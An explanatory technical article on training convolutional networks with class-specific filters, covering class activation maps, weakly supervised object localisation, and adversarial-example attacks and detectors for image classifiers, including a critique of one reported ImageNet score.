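# Class-specific convolutional filters for locating objects and detecting adversarial examples

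## Filters, activation maps and adversarial examples

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "horse" or "truck". For most of the 2010s the usual design was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each hold many small learned pattern detectors, or filters. In an ordinary convolutional network, a single filter tends to respond to objects of several classes. A class-specific filter responds strongly to one class, or a few, and weakly to the rest. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, proposed a way to train networks with such filters in the last convolutional layer. They then tested the filters on finding objects in pictures and detecting pictures altered to fool the classifier.

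### From a picture to a class score

Take a colour photograph of a cat, 128 pixels wide and 128 high, which is the size Liang and colleagues used in one of their experiments. The network receives it as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights that slides over these grids. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is a new grid, the filter's activation map, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern. Filters in the second layer do the same to the first layer's maps, and so on up the stack. Early filters respond to edges and curves, later ones to things like wheels or floppy ears, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Zoom In*. (Papers also call a filter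 a channel, a unit or a neuron.)

Liang and colleagues used ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, for the cat photograph. The network's last convolutional layer has 2,048 filters, which turn the photograph into 2,048 small maps. Global average pooling then reduces each map to its mean, which is the filter's pooled activation.

*Network In Network* (2013) proposed this pooling step as a replacement for the fully connected layers at the end of earlier networks, which were prone to overfitting. In that first version every class had exactly one map of its own, and the map's average went straight in as the class score. So the idea of tying a filter to a class is older than the work on class-specific filters. ResNet-152 and most of its relatives have no such one-to-one tie. They put a linear layer after the pooling, with a weight $w_{ck}$ for every pairing of a class $c$ and a filter $k$. If $a_k$ is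 the pooled activation of filter $k$, the score for class $c$ is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k$$

plus a constant that matters little here. With six classes and 2,048 filters, that makes 12,288 weights. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

### Why the last maps keep a rough position

Pooling discards all information about where things are, but the maps just before it still have some. Each cell of a late map depends on a patch of the picture, called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) shows how to calculate where that patch lies. The centres of neighbouring patches are a fixed number of pixels apart, called the effective stride. The documentation of their *receptive field* library gives a stride of 32 pixels for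 ResNet-152. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels therefore gives a 4 by 4 grid of cells arranged like the picture, with the top left cell corresponding to the top left of the picture.

Sixteen cells give only a coarse location, and the wide receptive field of each cell blurs it further. The same documentation gives ResNet-152 a receptive field 1,507 pixels across, far wider than the whole photograph, so in principle any cell can respond to anything in the photograph. In practice, pixels near the centre of the field have much more influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that influence follows a bell curve and that the part with a real effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. A bright cell is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that the pattern lies near that spot.

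To lay a map over the photograph, researchers stretch the map to the photograph's size, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel an average of the four nearest cells, weighted by closeness. The stretched map looks smooth but has no more detail than the 16 numbers it came from, so an outline drawn from it will not follow a cat's tail.

### One filter for cats and cars

InceptionV1, a classifier also known as GoogLeNet, contains a filter that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share a visual feature, such as a curve or sheen, by looking at images optimised to activate the filter. They found whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element, and call such a filter polysemantic. When it is active, the picture may contain a cat or a car, and the other filters are needed to tell which.

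Liang and colleagues call the general condition filter-class entanglement. Each filter responds to many classes, and each class relies on many filters.

A filter that responds to several parts of one class is different from a filter that responds to several classes. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu point out that an ordinary filter in a late layer may respond to both a cat's head and its leg, and they set out to train filters that each represent a single part. A filter that responds only to the heads and legs of cats is still class-specific, even though it doesn't have a single meaning.

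Single filters may also not be the natural thing to study in an ordinary network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the test images that most strongly activate one unit, then those that most strongly activate a random weighted mixture of units. The second collection looked as coherent as the first. They concluded that the layer as a whole, rather than any individual unit, carries the meaning. If that is right, anyone who wants filters tied to specific classes has to train for them. Liang and colleagues do this with a class-specific gate, a learned matrix that for part of training blocks a filter's output for all but its assigned classes.

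### Class activation maps

A single filter's map shows where one pattern occurs. To see which parts of the picture speak for "cat" as a whole, one has to combine the maps, and Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that the network already contains the right recipe. They weight each map by the same number the linear layer uses for that filter and class, and add them up:

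$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, A_k(i,j)$$

Here $A_k(i,j)$ is the activation of filter $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM) for class $c$. Pooling and the linear layer only average and add, so they can be applied in either order, and so the average of $M_c$ over the grid equals the class score $S_c$.

Suppose two filters each produce a 2-by-2 grid of activations. Filter 1 has activation 4 in the top left cell and zero elsewhere, filter 2 has 4 in the bottom right and zero elsewhere, and their weights for "cat" are 1 and −0.5. The cat map is then 4 in the top left, −2 in the bottom right and zero in the other two cells, so its average is 0.5. Pooling first gives the same score, because each filter's average activation is 1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The map therefore splits the score exactly among positions, including positions that count against the class. The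 split is exact only in networks that end with global average pooling and one linear layer.

Locating an object from an activation map requires a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues kept every position above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece, while Liang and colleagues kept the top 30% of values. The size of the map's grid also affects localisation. Zhou and colleagues modified GoogLeNet so that its last maps had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. Its localisation error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 49.3% to 43.0% with five guesses allowed per picture, even though the modified network classified slightly worse. They attributed the gain to the finer grid, but they had also added a layer and retrained the network.

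### Training without boxes, and how to score the result

Most systems that locate objects learn from pictures in which people have drawn a box or an outline around each object, which is slow work. In weakly supervised object localisation, the network trains on pictures labelled only with a class name, and researchers infer the object's position from the network's activation maps. They use boxes and outlines only afterwards, to check how accurately the maps locate objects.

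The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Say the cat covers 4,000 pixels, the predicted region covers 5,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 4,000 + 5,000 − 3,000 = 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000 / 6,000 = 0.5. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0.

This IoU is hard to interpret without knowing how large the objects are. A prediction that marks the entire picture has an IoU equal to the fraction of the picture that the object fills. If cats fill half of each photograph, that prediction also gets 0.5.

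### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term. They made hard-to-see changes to photographs that the classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every example they showed "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. In one of their tests, a model correctly classified 51% of handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but none of the digits with far smaller adversarial changes.

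Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why tiny changes can add up. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises their weighted sum, and the weights have average size $m$, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With weights around 0.1 and a shift of 0.031, each value moves the sum by only about 0.003, but together they move it by about 9.5. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

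*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an attack by its goal, the changes it may make and what the attacker knows. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, whereas a black-box attacker can only query the model. The limit on the changes is called the attacker's budget. Often it limits how much each pixel value may change, but not how many pixels change (the $L_\infty$ distance). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also considers the number of altered pixels ($L_0$) and the Euclidean distance ($L_2$). Liang and colleagues set a budget of 0.031 for two of their attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file.

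Three attacks recur in this literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, increases the classifier's loss (the measure of its error) in a single step, moving every pixel value by the full budget in the direction the gradient gives.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the same loss over many smaller steps and brings the picture back within the budget after each one.
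- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty that falls as the target class's score overtakes all the others.

FGSM takes little compute but is a weak attack. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Whether a defence looks effective can depend on the attack used to test it. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it on every image they tried. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, is an even harder test.

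### Detectors

One can try to detect adversarial inputs instead of making the classifier resist them. A detector is a second classifier, or just a score, used to distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones, often based on the first network's activations. Liang and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, on the pooled activations from every convolutional layer.

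The reported error rate is the share of all inputs that the detector puts in the wrong group. It combines two mistakes with very different consequences: a missed attack, and a false alarm, where the detector flags an ordinary input as adversarial. A detector that misses 5 of 100 adversarial pictures and flags 3 of 100 ordinary ones has an error rate of only 4% (8 in 200). But in a service where one picture in a thousand is adversarial, it would raise about 30 false alarms for every attack it catches.

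Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which an input counts as adversarial. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. If two adversarial pictures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two ordinary ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the adversarial picture scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

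Class-specific filters might help both to locate objects and to detect adversarial examples. If the filters for "cat" respond to little besides cats, their activation maps should cover a cat and leave out the sofa it is sitting on, even if no one has drawn bounding boxes on the training images. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network classifies it as a truck, the altered picture may produce an unusual mix of filter activations, which a detector could pick up.

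## How a network is trained to have class-specific filters

Classifiers usually learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. This loss depends only on the final scores, so it does not penalise a filter that responds to both cats and cars as long as other filters distinguish the two. Ordinary training therefore does not push filters to specialise.

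### Assigning filters by hand

The most direct way to make filters specialise is to give each class one map, as *Network In Network* does. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, that network misclassified 10.41% of the test images. With a fully connected layer in place of the pooling, the error was 11.59%, or 10.88% with dropout, a standard method for reducing overfitting. Tying maps to classes did not reduce accuracy there, but it leaves each class with only one map.

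*Learning Discriminative Features via Label Consistent Neural Network* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) assigns several units in a layer to each class. If the units don't divide evenly, the extra units go to the classes whose examples vary most. In a small example with seven units and three classes, units 1 and 2 belong to class 1, units 3 to 5 to class 2, and units 6 and 7 to class 3. The ideal pattern for a class 1 picture is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and training penalizes the squared distance between this pattern and the layer's output multiplied by a learned matrix. Because the matrix mixes the units' outputs, the original units can still respond to several classes. For a network that classifies still frames from UCF101, a collection of action videos, the penalty raised accuracy from 77.48% to 80.7%.

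In *Learning a Discriminative Filter Bank within a CNN for Fine-grained Recognition*, Wang, Morariu and Davis (2016) gave each class ten filters of its own, without using such a matrix. For 200 bird species, this makes 2,000 filters. The network takes each filter's highest response anywhere in the picture, averages the ten values for each class, and feeds the averages straight into a softmax loss. With a random start, training could settle on a useless solution in which all the averages were zero or constant, so Wang and colleagues started each filter from a typical patch of its own class's training pictures.

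Both methods require someone to decide in advance how many filters each class gets. They also provide no way for similar classes to share a filter, although a wheel detector is useful for both cars and trucks.

Zhang and colleagues let training determine which category each filter belongs to, but they wanted each filter to detect a single object part. They compare each filter's map with a set of templates. Each positive template has one peak, at one of the possible positions, and a single negative template represents the part's absence. The loss is lower when a filter's map matches a positive template on images of its own category and the negative template on all other images. A filter's category is the one whose images activate it most. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later paper on part filters, also avoids manual assignment and relies on the negative template to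 sort filters into categories.

Part filters lowered the accuracy of VGG-16 (a 16-layer network) from 98.66% to 95.39% at telling one PASCAL animal from everything else, but raised it from 89.71% to 91.60% at choosing among six animals. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks (ResNets) because their layer-skipping connections tend to mix the patterns of different filters in one map. Liang and colleagues used their gate mainly in residual networks.

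### The gate and its two paths

Liang and colleagues learn the assignment of filters to classes together with the filters. Their class-specific gate is a matrix $G$ with a row for each of $C$ classes and a column for each of $K$ filters. Each entry $G_{ck}$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 lets the full output of filter $k$ through on pictures of class $c$ and 0 blocks it. The gate is 10 by 64 for their CIFAR-10 network and 6 by 2,048 for the network they trained on six PASCAL animals.

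There are two ways from the last convolutional layer to the class scores. The standard path is the ordinary one, in which the pooled activations $a_k$ go to the linear layer unchanged. On the gated path, the network first multiplies each filter's map by the entry for the picture's true class $y$. The score for class $c$ becomes

$$S^G_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, G_{yk}\, a_k$$

Both paths use the same filters and the same weights $w_{ck}$. The row of $G$ depends on the picture's label, not on which class's score the network is computing. A filter that is open for cats can therefore raise or lower any class's score, but only on pictures of cats.

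In the ideal case every column of $G$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the gated path classifies about as well as the standard one. Liang and colleagues saw two obstacles to training for this directly. Several classes often share a high-level feature, and gradient descent can't search through matrices of zeros and ones. They therefore allowed intermediate values and minimised

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde{y}) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde{y}^G) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1, g)$$

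The first two terms are the cross-entropies of the standard path's prediction $\tilde{y}$ and the gated path's prediction $\tilde{y}^G$. In the third, $\lVert G \rVert_1$ is the sum of all the gates and $g$ is a limit on that sum. The penalty $d$ is zero when the sum is within the limit and grows as the sum rises above it. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the second and third terms.

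The largest gate in each column must also equal 1 throughout training, so every filter stays fully open for at least one class. Otherwise, training could meet the limit by shrinking every gate a little or by closing some filters to all classes. This rule means the sum of the gates can't fall below $K$, so the limit $g$ must be at least $K$.

The limit $g$ allowed much more sharing in some experiments than in others. Liang and colleagues give a target range for the average gate, and $g$ follows from the upper end of that range. For CIFAR-10, $g$ is 64, the lowest value possible, so the loss penalises any sharing. For the six animals it is about 2,458, or 1.2 per filter. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 512 filters, it is 51,200, which would let each filter serve 100 classes.

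Some networks were also trained with a gate fixed by hand, to make the filters easier to study. For CIFAR-10, this gate gives each class six filters of its own, and all classes share the remaining four. These numbers come from 20 networks with learned gates. This is a little odd, because the gate of the main CIFAR-10 network has an average entry of 0.1000, which leaves no room for shared filters. Presumably some of the 20 had a looser limit.

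### One update of a small gate

In a small example, a network has two classes, "cat" and "truck", three filters and a limit of 3.6. The input is a picture of a cat, and the filters' pooled activations are 1, 2 and 0. Filter 1 has weight 0.5 for "cat" and −0.5 for "truck", and filter 2 has the opposite weights. Filter 3's weights don't matter here because its activation is 0. The cat row of the gate is (1, 0.5, 0.4).

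On the gated path the cat score is 0.5 × 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0. The truck score is also 0, so the network gives each class 50%. The gradient of the cross-entropy for each gate in the cat row is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial G_{yk}} = a_k \sum_c (p_c - t_c)\, w_{ck}$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. This comes to −0.5 for filter 1, +1 for filter 2 and 0 for filter 3. The truck row gets nothing, since the picture is not a truck.

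The gates add up to 4.5, which is over the limit, so the penalty also applies. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and a penalty equal to the amount over the limit, it adds 0.1 to the gradient of every gate. A step of size 0.5 (far larger than a real one, to make the changes visible) then gives the middle rows of the table. Finally, the algorithm divides each column by its largest entry and sets negative values to zero.

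| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, before | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Truck, before | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, after the step | 1.2 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Truck, after the step | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cat, after rescaling and clipping | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Truck, after rescaling and clipping | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |

The gate for cats now blocks filter 2, which contributed to the "truck" score. With the new gate and the same weights, the gated path gives "cat" a probability of 73%. The sum of the gates has dropped to about 3.83, which is still over the limit, so the penalty continues to apply.

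The rescaling, not the penalty, caused most of the fall in filter 1's truck gate from 0.6 to 0.46. Whenever the largest gate in a column grows past 1, the rescaling shrinks the other gates in that column. On ImageNet, the average gate fell to 0.0016 although the limit was 0.1, and Liang and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling.

The gate is very sparse. Its 512,000 entries average 0.0016, so they total about 820 across 1,000 classes. At least 150 ImageNet classes therefore had no fully open filter.

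### Why the paths alternate, and why the gate disappears

Liang and colleagues trained the standard and gated paths in separate epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures). In a standard epoch, training updates only the network's weights, using the first term of the loss $L$. In a gated epoch, it updates both the gate and the weights, using the second and third terms. They found that running both paths on every picture and adding up the losses, as the formula for $L$ suggests, would probably converge badly. Most filters are blocked on the gated path, so its gradient is much weaker than the standard path's and would have little effect on the combined gradient.

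On CIFAR-10, training ran for 200 epochs, and one in every three was gated. For the animals, the network was pretrained on ImageNet, then trained for ten standard epochs before two in every three were gated. Accuracy fluctuated with the schedule at first but ended slightly higher than with joint training.

At test time, the network runs only the standard path. It can't use the gate, because choosing the gate's row requires the true label, which the network is supposed to predict. Any specialisation must therefore already be in the weights, since the gate is no longer there to block a truck filter that responds to a cat.

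The gate alone may not achieve this. In the example, filter 2 has a cat gate of 0, so it gets no gradient from cat pictures on the gated path. Its response to cats is ignored there but not reduced, so the reduction has to come from the standard epochs. Without the gate, the same cat scores −0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "truck", a 27% chance of "cat", because filter 2 still has an activation of 2. A standard update will push that activation down. Liang and colleagues give a similar account in their appendix, where they explain that a filter has to respond as little as possible to the classes for which it is blocked if the two paths are to produce similar outputs.

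But a standard epoch can also undo specialisation, because it lets the network use a truck filter's faint response to cats as evidence for "cat". How class-specific the filters end up depends on the balance between the two kinds of epoch, so their class-specificity has to be measured.

### Measuring class-specificity

Liang and colleagues use mutual information for this. The mutual information between a filter's pooled activation and a class is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces one's uncertainty about whether the picture belongs to that class. It is zero if the activation has no bearing on the class. The mutual information score (MIS) takes each filter's highest value over all classes and averages these over the filters:

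$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \max_c\, I(a_k; \mathbf{1}_{y=c})$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{y=c}$ is 1 if the picture's class is $c$ and 0 otherwise. Liang and colleagues estimated the values with a standard routine from the software library scikit-learn, which gives them in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Knowing the activation can't remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with. If a class makes up a fraction $p$ of the pictures, the uncertainty about membership is its entropy,

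$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln (1-p)$$

and this is a ceiling on the score. With ten equally common classes, $p$ is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.325 nats. A perfect cat filter, always on for cats and always off otherwise, would reach it. A filter that is always on for cats and dogs and off for the other eight classes would score 0.186.

MIS gives the same score, 0.325, to a filter that is active only on cats and to one that is active on everything except cats. This is because the second filter's inactivity identifies a cat just as well as the first filter's activity does. However, the second filter isn't class-specific in the sense that matters for finding objects.

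The table sets the gated networks beside standard ones. The ceilings are not in the original; they assume equally common classes.

| Data | Network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, gated | MIS, standard | MIS, gated | Ceiling on MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.9169 | 0.9192 | 0.1119 | 0.1603 | 0.325 |
| Six PASCAL animals | ResNet-152 | 0.8447 | 0.8518 | 0.1428 | 0.1998 | 0.451 |
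| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6976 | 0.6784 | 0.5514 | 0.6259 | 0.008 |

MIS rose by about 40% on CIFAR-10 and the animals, but the filters are still well short of ideal. The gated CIFAR-10 network reaches about half the maximum MIS, and its average filter scores slightly lower than the perfect cat-and-dog filter would. That network's gate matrix assigns almost exactly one class to each filter, so the filters match it only partly. For most filters, though, the class with the strongest gate also has the highest mutual information.

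Liang and colleagues describe the gated networks' accuracy as comparable or slightly better. "Comparable" is fair for the two small data sets. The gated network classified 23 more of the 10,000 pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 12 more of the 1,700 on the animals, and either gain could easily be chance. On ImageNet it lost almost two percentage points, which is too much to attribute to chance on a test set of that size.

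The comparison on the animals has another weakness. According to the preprint's appendix, the layers frozen (excluded from further training) were those up to the second of four large blocks in the standard network and up to the third in the gated one. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues state instead in *Appendix for Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, the version that the conference published, that only the last two small blocks, the gate and the linear layer were trainable. The learning rate was also 100 times higher on the gated path. If the standard network trained at the standard path's rate throughout, the gate was not the only difference between the two networks. This also matters for the localisation scores, which come from the same ResNet-152s.

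### The ImageNet score cannot be right

One row of the table reports mutual information scores above the possible maximum. An ImageNet class makes up about one picture in 1,000, so its entropy is only 0.0079 nats, and no filter can have more mutual information with the class than that. The printed scores, 0.5514 and 0.6259, are about 70 and 79 times that limit.

Using bits instead of nats would raise the ceiling only to 0.0114. The formula could give 0.6259 nats only if the class made up nearly a third of the pictures, so Liang and colleagues must have calculated something else for ImageNet. They may have used a sample in which each class was far more common, for instance by comparing each class's pictures with an equal number of others. Or they may have measured each filter's information about the whole label, which has 1,000 possible values and therefore a ceiling of 6.9 nats. They don't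 explain the figure in the paper or its appendix.

If both ImageNet scores were computed in the same way, the gated network may still have the more class-specific filters. But readers can't tell how specific those filters are, or compare the scores with those in the other rows. The sparse gate doesn't show how specific the filters are either, because the network runs without it at test time. The evidence for class-specific filters in the CSG experiments therefore rests on data sets with ten and six classes.

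### PICNN: drawing the assignment at random

*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) learns the assignment differently. It also uses a matrix with a row per class and a column per filter, but the entries are probabilities. For a picture of class $c$, the network independently keeps each filter $k$'s map with probability $P_{ck}$ and otherwise sets it to zero. The full maps and the masked maps then go through the same classifier, and training minimises the sum of the two cross-entropies, with the masked one counting double. Both paths run at every step instead of alternating, and there is no separate penalty on the size of the matrix.

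The trouble with coin tosses is that gradient descent needs to know how a small change in $P_{ck}$ would change the loss, and the result of a toss is either 0 or 1 with nothing in between. Guo and colleagues get round this by rewriting the toss. They draw a number $\epsilon$ evenly from between 0 and 1 and set

$$z_k = P_{ck} + \eta_k$$

where $\eta_k$ is $1 - P_{ck}$ if $P_{ck} \geq \epsilon$, and $-P_{ck}$ otherwise. Suppose $P_{ck}$ is 0.7. A draw of 0.4 makes $\eta_k$ equal to 0.3 and $z_k$ equal to 1, while a draw of 0.9 makes them −0.7 and 0. The outcome is the same as a toss with a 70% chance of a 1. But if training treats $\eta_k$ as a constant, $z_k$ rises one for one with $P_{ck}$, and the gradient can pass straight through.

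This is a useful shortcut but not an exact derivative, because $\eta_k$ does depend on $P_{ck}$. Guo and colleagues criticise the main alternative, a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax, for introducing bias, but their own method is open to the same objection. Their method, which uses coin tosses, did work better in their test. With Gumbel-Softmax, a CIFAR-10 network still classified 91.0% of pictures correctly after losing the filters assigned to the class in question, so those filters were hardly essential. With coin tosses, accuracy after the same removal was 33.3%.

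### The label leak

Guo and colleagues found a problem that is also relevant to the class-specific gate. If the true label determines the mask, the classifier can infer the label from the mask. For example, if the cat mask leaves filters 1 to 10 open and the truck mask leaves filters 11 to 20 open, the classifier can get every training picture right on the masked path by checking which group isn't zero, whatever the picture contains. When they trained a network this way, the loss on the masked path soon dropped to zero, and the filters learned nothing more from it.

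The remedy is to choose the mask using a label drawn at random from the network's own prediction. If the unmasked path gives a picture 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", the cat mask is chosen 60% of the time. Like the coin tosses, this draw has to be rewritten so that gradients can pass through it. Late in training the drawn label is nearly always the true one, so the mask again reveals the true label, but by then the network has computed that label from the picture. With this change the loss on the masked path no longer collapsed.

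Liang and colleagues' gate uses the true label, so a network trained with it could use the same shortcut. The standard epochs offer some protection, because without a gate there is no mask to exploit and the network has to recognise the picture, but they don't make the gated epochs more useful. A low loss on the gated path may mean that the cat filters have learned to recognise cats, or only that they were the filters left open. The higher MIS on CIFAR-10 and the animals suggests some real specialisation. But when Guo and colleagues trained networks with the gate themselves, the MIS was lower than that of standard networks. They demonstrated the leak only in their own design, not in Liang and colleagues' gate, so it is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the lower MIS.

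### What PICNN costs with more classes

With ten classes, PICNN has almost no effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.952 to 0.951 and raised its MIS from 0.191 to 0.243. By Guo and colleagues' count, PICNN had the higher accuracy in 14 of 21 combinations of network and data set with at most ten classes. Training took at most 5% longer.

With 100 or 200 classes the cost is plain. These results are also for ResNet-18, and the ceilings again assume equally common classes.

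| Data | Classes | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, PICNN | MIS, standard | MIS, PICNN | Ceiling on MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.755 | 0.724 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.056 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.619 | 0.555 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

Accuracy falls by 3.1 percentage points with 100 classes and 6.4 with 200. Together with the drop Liang and colleagues found on ImageNet, this suggests that class-specific filters reduce accuracy more as the number of classes grows. One likely reason is that a fixed number of filters must be divided among more classes, and more of those classes resemble one another and would do better sharing filters. The data sets also differ in other ways, so three results can't prove that the number of classes is responsible.

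As the definition requires, all four MIS values are below their ceilings and fall as the classes get rarer. This is further reason to think the problem was in the earlier work's ImageNet score rather than in the measure. Relative to the ceiling, PICNN's filters are about as class-specific with 100 or 200 classes as the gated network's were with ten.

Guo and colleagues also report how accurately each network classifies using only the filters assigned to a class. On CIFAR-100, this accuracy is 0.707 for PICNN and 0.039 for the standard network. A standard network has no assigned filters, so they picked some at random, which makes the contrast less impressive. A more informative result is that PICNN's accuracy with only the assigned filters is within two percentage points of its accuracy with all its filters.

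They also tried the method on one vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention. On CIFAR-10, its MIS rose from 0.066 to 0.096 and its accuracy went from 0.799 to 0.802. Both accuracies are far below the 0.95 that the much smaller ResNet-18 reached on the same pictures, so the transformer was rather weak, and it had only ten classes to tell apart.

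## The theoretical case for both uses

Liang and colleagues base both uses on the expectation that the filters active in the last convolutional layer will match the class in the picture. Both arguments hold in an ideal network, but each has steps that training doesn't guarantee.

### Reducing the map to a class's own filters

The class activation map for "cat" adds up the maps of all the filters. If $F$ is the group of filters that belong to cats, the sum splits in two:

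$$M_{\text{cat}}(i,j) = \sum_{k \in F} w_{\text{cat},k}\, A_k(i,j) + \sum_{k \notin F} w_{\text{cat},k}\, A_k(i,j)$$

When the filters of other classes stay near zero on a picture of a cat, the second sum is also near zero, so the cat map consists almost entirely of the weighted maps of the cat filters. An ordinary network has no group of filters specific to cats. It may have a filter that responds to both cats and sofas, and if that filter has a positive weight for "cat", it will brighten the sofa in the cat map.

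If a dog sits next to the cat, the dog filters will respond, so the second sum doesn't vanish. Its effect depends on those filters' weights for "cat". On the gated path, pictures of dogs open the dog filters, and the cross-entropy lowers any weight that lets them raise the cat score. Their weights for "cat" should therefore become negative, and the dog should darken its part of the cat map.

A filter whose activation is "near zero" can still produce a bright spot in the map, because the usual measure of class-specificity uses pooled activations. On a 4 by 4 grid, for example, a pooled activation of 0.1 can come from one cell at 1.6 and fifteen cells at zero.

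Class-specific filters should also improve localization because a filter for one class would no longer shrink the maps of similar classes. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, by Bae, Noh and Kim, describes a filter that responds to the bodies of both cats and dogs because they look alike. Its weight for "dog" is negative, so it subtracts from the dog map where the dog's body is, and the map shrinks towards the head. Bae and colleagues found this to be common. On ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs, maps built only from negatively weighted filters overlapped the true boxes about as much as maps built from positively weighted ones. If the cat-body filter did not respond to dogs, the dog map would cover more of the dog. Bae and colleagues used a simpler remedy, setting the negative weights to zero when building the map.

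### A cat filter need not respond to the cat

The reduction determines which filters make up the cat map, but not where in the picture they respond. Gated training discourages a cat filter from responding to pictures of other classes. But the only label is the class name, so the loss doesn't distinguish the cat from the rest of a cat picture. Whether a pattern suits a class-specific filter therefore depends on which pictures contain it, not on whether it is part of the animal. The table gives four made-up cases.

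| Pattern | Appears in pictures of | Part of the cat? | Suits a class-specific cat filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | Cats | Yes | Yes |
| Fur | Cats and dogs | Yes | No |
| Sofa | Cats and dogs | No | No |
| Scratching post | Cats | No | Yes |

So class-specific training should remove the sofa from the map, but not the scratching post. It may also remove the fur, which covers most of the cat, unless the gate lets cats and dogs share a fur filter. Losing the fur would make the map smaller, the opposite of the improvement that Bae and colleagues' analysis suggests. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

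The scratching post is a problem for any method that learns only from class labels. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. They assume each patch of a picture shows one recognisable cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water, and that the method has the exact probability of the class given each cue. Even then, a cut-off can separate object from background only if every object cue is at least as strong evidence for the class as every background cue.

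Suppose 80% of pictures with water show a duck, but only 60% of pictures with webbed feet do. A cut-off of 70% keeps only the water, and a cut-off of 50% keeps both, but no cut-off keeps only the feet. Choe and colleagues suggest changing the training data, for example by adding pictures of water without ducks. A gate can't replace those pictures, because it learns from the same labels as the rest of the network.

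Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, developed a way to check how often a class's most important filters respond to something other than the object. They took a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, which tends to make filters easier to interpret, and picked the five filters that contributed most to each class's score. Crowd workers looked at the images that activated each filter most, overlaid with activation maps, and judged whether the filter responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

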